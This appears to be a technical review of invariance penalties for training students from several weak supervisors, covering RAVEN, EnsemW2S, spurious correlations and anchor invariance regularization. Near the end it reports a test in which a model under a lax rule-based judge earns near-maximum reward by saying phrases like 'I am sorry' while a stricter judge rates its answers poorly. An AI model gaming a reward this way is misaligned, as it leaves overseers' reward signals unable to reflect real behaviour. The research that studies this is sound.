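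If accuracy falls on inputs that both supervisors get right, that is a sign that the penalty is removing the truth. In the example with unequal accuracy, accuracy on these inputs falls from 100% to 64%, and rescaling the labels would fix the problem. If the predictions have also shrunk towards zero on every kind of input, the penalty may be too strong.

Shared mistakes are the hardest group to measure because they are the rarest, at 9% to 21% of the inputs in these examples. At 9%, a random sample of 400 gold-labeled inputs contains about 36 shared mistakes, and an accuracy near 50% on 36 inputs has a standard error of about 8 points.

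### Checking the condition on new inputs

With shared inputs, a strong IRMv1 penalty should make the student's predictions uncorrelated with every difference between supervisors. The developer can check this without gold labels by having two supervisors label new inputs and averaging

$$f(X)\,(Y_2 - Y_1)$$

In the example with unequal shared bias, the expected value is 0.12 for the pooled student and 0 for the invariant one. With 400 inputs, the standard error for the pooled student is about 0.024, which is small enough to tell the two students apart easily. If inputs are randomly assigned to supervisors, the developer can instead subtract the average of $f(X)Y_1$ on the first supervisor's inputs from the average of $f(X)Y_2$ on the second's. With 400 labels from each supervisor, the standard error is about 0.035.

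The inputs must be new because a student that has memorized the average of its training labels gets exactly zero on the training inputs. Dividing the result by the typical size of the predictions also helps, because otherwise a student that predicts almost 0 everywhere will seem to pass.

A nonzero result on new inputs means that the penalty was too weak, that training stopped at a poor solution, or that the student memorized labels. A student can also get a result of zero without having learned the truth, as the invariant student does in the example with unequal accuracy, where it judges answers only by length.

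For a stricter check, the developer sorts the new inputs into groups with similar predictions and compares the supervisors' average labels within each group. A student can pass the first check and fail this one, as in the earlier example where IRMv1 copied one supervisor although the two disagreed about every input. For general environments, Kamath and colleagues suggest the even stronger requirement that the label and the representation have the same joint distribution in every environment. When the supervisors give binary labels to the same inputs, this is no stronger than ordinary invariance, because the representation already has the same distribution for every supervisor.

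### Experiments that come close

No published experiment appears to have applied IRM with weak supervisors as the environments and tested the student on gold labels. The closest is probably the 2018 system for Chinese named entity recognition, whose discriminator imposed nearly the same condition on part of the model.

*Invariant Gradient Alignment for Robust Reasoning Distillation* (Cheng, 2026) applies invariance learning to training one model on another's outputs. It builds its environments from logically equivalent versions of the same problem rather than from different supervisors. Comparing a student across these versions can show whether it depends on the wording, but not whether it has copied its teacher's errors.

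Other experiments use several weak supervisors without an invariance penalty. They are informative about what a student gains from knowing who supplied each label.

### RAVEN favours the supervisors that agree with the student

Jeon, Sobotka and colleagues (2025), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts*, studied supervisors that label unfamiliar inputs. In a preliminary test, they distorted ImageNet photographs in 19 ways, such as adding blur or fog. For 11 of the distortions, a student trained on one supervisor's labels was less accurate than that supervisor.

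Their method, RAVEN, combines several supervisors' labels with weights $\theta_e$ that are positive and sum to one. Training has two stages:

1. The student trains with equal weights, using only inputs on which all the supervisors agree.
2. It then trains on all the inputs, while the method alternately updates the student and the weights to reduce the same loss.

In the main image tests, the supervisors were AlexNet models trained from different random starting points, and the student was a linear classifier on DINO features. The table gives average accuracies over ten runs. RAVEN and equal weighting each used three supervisors.

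| Test | Supervisors | Student of one supervisor | Equal weights | Student of the best supervisor | RAVEN | Gold labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wildlife, new cameras | 43.8% | 46.8% | 49.4% | 53.2% | 52.8% | 94.8% |
| Tissue, new hospitals | 66.9% | 67.8% | 72.2% | 73.2% | 73.7% | 97.9% |
| Satellite images, new period | 26.2% | 25.7% | 27.5% | 28.6% | 29.5% | 59.7% |

RAVEN beat equal weighting by 1.5 to 3.4 points. Jeon and colleagues describe this as a 55% improvement in PGR, but that figure is relative. Average PGR rose from 0.10 to 0.16, so most of the gap remained.

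Training on the best supervisor alone achieves much of RAVEN's gain. A student trained this way averaged 51.7% accuracy over the three tests, compared with 52.0% for RAVEN. The difference is negligible, since RAVEN's accuracy varied by about three points between runs. RAVEN's practical advantage is that it usually found the best supervisor without gold labels.

To see how, hold the student fixed. The loss is then

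$$\sum_e \theta_e C_e$$

where $C_e$ is the average cross-entropy between supervisor $e$'s labels and the student's predictions. This is lowest when all the weight is on the supervisor with the smallest $C_e$, which is roughly the one that agrees most with the student. Jeon and colleagues' explanation assumes that the supervisors' combined prediction resembles that of the best supervisor. The student first learns the combined prediction, so the best supervisor then agrees with it most.

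A shared bias can reverse this. In the example with unequal shared bias, a student trained with equal weights judges answers by length. It agrees with 75% of the labels from supervisor 1 and 85% of those from supervisor 2, so the weights move towards supervisor 2, the more biased one. Starting with inputs on which the supervisors agree doesn't help, because the two agree on 54% of the correct short answers and both are wrong in 78% of those cases. Removing the bias would require a negative weight on supervisor 2, which RAVEN does not allow.

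The methods also differ when one supervisor is simply more accurate than the other. In the example with unequal accuracy, the student trained with equal weights agrees with the better supervisor on 80% of inputs and with the other on 60%. RAVEN therefore moves towards the better supervisor, while an invariance penalty moves away from it.

RAVEN did not always choose the best supervisor. In the wildlife and tissue tests, supervisor accuracies varied more in the runs where it chose wrongly than in the runs where it chose correctly, and the choice matters more when accuracies vary more.

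RAVEN also helped with chatbot preferences. The supervisors were trained on judgements of helpfulness and then labelled pairs of replies for harmlessness. GPT-4o chose the trained students' replies over those from before training in 62.7% of cases when the supervisors had equal weights, 64.0% with RAVEN and 67.0% when the students learned from correct preference labels.

Jeon and colleagues caution that models that differ only in their random starting point may not represent the variety of human annotators. When they trained the supervisors on data from different cameras, hospitals or periods, RAVEN averaged 51.2%, compared with 49.4% for equal weights. None of the results show how the student did on inputs that all the supervisors got wrong, so we can't tell from them whether RAVEN reduces or reinforces shared errors.

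### Specialists, opinions and boosting

Liu and Alahi show how much a student can gain when supervisors know different things. They divided the 1,000 ImageNet classes among two, four or eight specialist supervisors. Sending each photograph to the right specialist, which requires knowing the correct class, raised label accuracy by more than five percentage points each time the number of supervisors doubled. Their method instead picks the label closest to the student's current prediction, and it achieved about two thirds of this rise.

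That rule needs specialists with clearly different fields. Jeon and colleagues adapted it to supervisors trained on different cameras, hospitals or periods, and it recovered only 1% of the performance gap on average, compared with 5% for equal weights. When they gave RAVEN separate weights for each input, average accuracy fell from 52.0% to 50.1%. If the student already has a bias, picking the label closest to its answer also favours labels with the same bias.

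Cui and colleagues treat the supervisors' labels as a sample of opinions, rather than treating each supervisor as a specialist. Their Bayesian method gives each supervisor a weight chosen in advance and trains the student to predict a distribution over the possible label probabilities, so it can represent uncertainty as well as the average opinion. They compared it with a weighted sum of the supervisors' losses and with FlyingSquid, which estimates the supervisors' accuracies and correlations without gold labels. The confidence term in the table rewards confidence in the student's own predictions, as in the original weak-to-strong experiments.

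| Training method | Three supervisors | Five supervisors | Five, without confidence term |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum of losses | 83.1% | 85.3% | 83.2% |
| FlyingSquid | 82.5% | 85.5% | 83.2% |
| Bayesian | 85.0% | 86.6% | 83.1% |

With three supervisors, the weighted sum did slightly worse than the best student trained on one of them, which reached 84.1%. FlyingSquid, which estimates the supervisors' accuracies, did no better. The Bayesian method did best, but only with the confidence term. Without that term, all three methods scored about the same with five supervisors as the best student trained on a single supervisor, which reached 83.2%. The gain therefore seems to depend on how the method uses the student's own predictions, not just on having more supervisors.

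With several supervisors, the PGR also depends on which supervisor's accuracy is used as the baseline. Cui and colleagues report a PGR of 0.83 for the Bayesian method with five supervisors, which is the average of the PGRs calculated from each one. The PGR is 0.81 with the most accurate supervisor as the baseline and 0.85 with the least accurate.

The supervisors in this experiment shared many mistakes. Any two agreed on about 75% of the test questions, which Cui and colleagues consider low and interpret as a sign that the supervisors complement each other. But supervisors who are each right 71% of the time would agree on only 59% if their mistakes were independent. Agreement of 75% implies that both were wrong on about 16% of the questions, twice the 8% expected by chance. The student's accuracy on those questions would be a better test of whether it had overcome its supervisors' shared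 errors.

Agrawal, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *EnsemW2S*, create supervisors that make different mistakes. They train small language models one after another on easy questions with known answers, and each new model concentrates on the words that earlier ones got wrong. The models then answer harder questions together to produce labels for the student. A model with error rate $\varepsilon$ has the weight

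$$\alpha = \log\frac{1-\varepsilon}{\varepsilon} - \log\frac{1-\varepsilon_0}{\varepsilon_0}$$

where $\varepsilon_0$ is the error rate of the original model before this training. If $\varepsilon_0$ is 40%, a model with a 30% error rate gets a weight of 0.44, and one with a 20% error rate gets 0.98. A model no better than the original gets no weight, and training stops.

The method improved students by up to 3.2% on questions like those in training and by up to 2.4% on harder ones. The method is close to the accuracy-weighted average that an invariant student should have to beat, but its weights come from easy questions, and a supervisor's relative accuracy may be different on hard ones. Its student also trains on the easy questions with known answers, so any method compared with it should have those answers too.

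### A teacher trained on unbalanced groups

A student can also do better or worse than its supervisor because of the mix of inputs. Liu, Dong and Lei (2025) studied this with a single teacher in *Does Weak-to-strong Generalization Happen under Spurious Correlations?*. In one of their datasets, the background matches the kind of bird in 95% of the photographs, and the other 5% are the minority group. A teacher trained on such data may learn to use the background, and its labels can pass this on to the student.

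They derive the errors of teacher and student for a linear model. The result is simplest if the student has plenty of inputs and represents the groups in a way unrelated to the teacher's. Let $q_T$ and $q_S$ be the minority shares in the data used to train the teacher and the student, and $q$ the share in the test data. The errors are then proportional to

$$p + s(q - q_T)^2 \ \text{(teacher)} \qquad \text{and} \qquad 1 + s(q_S - q_T)^2 \ \text{(student)}$$

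Here $s$ measures how far apart the groups are in the teacher's representation, and $p$, which is at least 2, grows with the number of features the teacher uses to represent them. For $p = 2$, $s = 20$ and a balanced test set, the errors are:

| Minority share for teacher | Minority share for student | Teacher's error | Student's error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10% | 5.2 | 1.0 |
| 10% | 50% | 5.2 | 4.2 |
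| 40% | 10% | 2.2 | 2.8 |

Balancing the student's data makes the student worse if the teacher's data were unbalanced. The teacher's estimates are most precise, on average, for the mix of inputs it was trained on. A student that cannot represent the teacher's group-specific errors learns their average over its own inputs, and this average is closest to zero when the student's inputs have the same mix as the teacher's.

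Experiments on four image datasets mostly followed this pattern. When the teacher was trained on unbalanced data, students outperformed it on all four datasets if their own inputs were equally unbalanced, but their advantage shrank as those inputs became more balanced. When the teacher was trained on balanced data, a larger share of minority examples in the student's inputs helped the student.

Liu and colleagues also propose a remedy that needs no group labels. After ordinary training, the student trains again on the inputs it is most confident about, with a loss that penalizes it less for contradicting the teacher. Accuracy improved in 67 of 70 comparisons. On the bird photographs, the average relative gain was 7% overall and 21% in the worst group, a difference that could not be seen from overall accuracy alone.

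This work uses only one teacher, so it cannot test invariance between supervisors, but its datasets could be used to do so. A researcher could train several teachers with minority shares of, say, 5%, 15% and 30%, so that each relies on the background to a different degree. The teachers would label the same photographs, and the researcher would compare a student trained with the penalty against the four alternatives, scoring each by group. The teachers would probably also differ in accuracy, so the test should include a version with rescaled labels.

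### An invariance penalty when some rewards are unreliable

The closest test of an invariance penalty that combines good and poor supervision comes from safety training. In *Towards Context-Invariant Safety Alignment for Large Language Models*, Wang, Yao and colleagues (2026) wanted a model to behave the same way however a request is worded. Their environments are different forms of the same task. Some have answers that a simple rule can check, such as multiple-choice answers. Others are open-ended, and a language model judges the answers, which makes the reward less reliable.

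They first tried V-REx. For two environments, the gradient of its penalty is proportional to

$$(R_1 - R_2)(\nabla R_1 - \nabla R_2)$$

If the model does better on the checkable form, training can close the gap by improving the open-ended answers or by making the checkable ones worse, and the penalty falls equally in both cases.

Their alternative, anchor invariance regularization (AIR), uses the checkable form as an anchor:

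$$\sum_{c \ne \text{anchor}} \left(R_c - \text{sg}[R_{\text{anchor}}]\right)^2$$

The stop-gradient operator, sg, treats the anchor's risk as a fixed number when computing the update, so the penalty cannot reduce the gap by directly making the model worse on the anchor. The penalty pushes the reward on open-ended answers up if it is below the anchor's and down if it is above, on the assumption that a higher reward means the model is exploiting the judge.

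Wang and colleagues trained Qwen-2.5-14B on safety, moral choices and mathematics. The table gives the share of tasks the model got right for every form of the prompt after training with GRPO, a standard reinforcement learning method, alone and with each penalty.

| Test | No penalty | V-REx | AIR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety, similar prompts | 71.2% | 35.4% | 84.6% |
| Moral choices, similar prompts | 34.3% | 7.2% | 59.9% |
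| Mathematics, similar prompts | 64.6% | 60.7% | 63.7% |
| Safety, new prompts | 13.7% | 8.8% | 60.8% |
| Moral choices, new prompts | 14.7% | 3.7% | 47.8% |
| Mathematics, new prompts | 40.7% | 42.5% | 61.1% |

V-REx hurt results badly on safety and moral choices but only a little on mathematics, where simple rules can check most answers, so the rewards are about equally reliable. This fits the algebra for supervisors of unequal accuracy, but in this experiment the form of the prompt also changes with the reliability of the reward, so the effect of the supervisor is not isolated.

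A further test replaced the judge with a rule that gave full reward to any open-ended answer containing a phrase such as "I am sorry". Without AIR, the model earned nearly the maximum reward, but a stricter judge rated its answers poorly. With AIR, the model also earned high rewards, and the stricter judge still rated its answers as safe.

It is tempting to use the most accurate supervisor as an anchor in the same way, but this does not work directly when supervisors label the same inputs. Take the supervisors $0.6T + 0.2b$ and $0.2T + 0.2b$, with the first as the anchor. With squared error, the student settles at

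$$f = \frac{y_1 + k\,y_2}{1 + k}, \qquad k = 1 + 2\lambda(R_2 - R_1)$$

The second supervisor's labels contain more random error, so $R_2$ stays above $R_1$, and a larger $\lambda$ gives the second supervisor more weight. As $\lambda$ grows, the student's prediction approaches $0.2T + 0.2b$. This is better than the $0.2b$ it would learn from ordinary V-REx, but it copies the less accurate supervisor. AIR can succeed with prompts because a model can learn to answer open-ended and multiple-choice questions equally well, but no student can predict a supervisor's random mistakes, so the gap between $R_1$ and $R_2$ remains.
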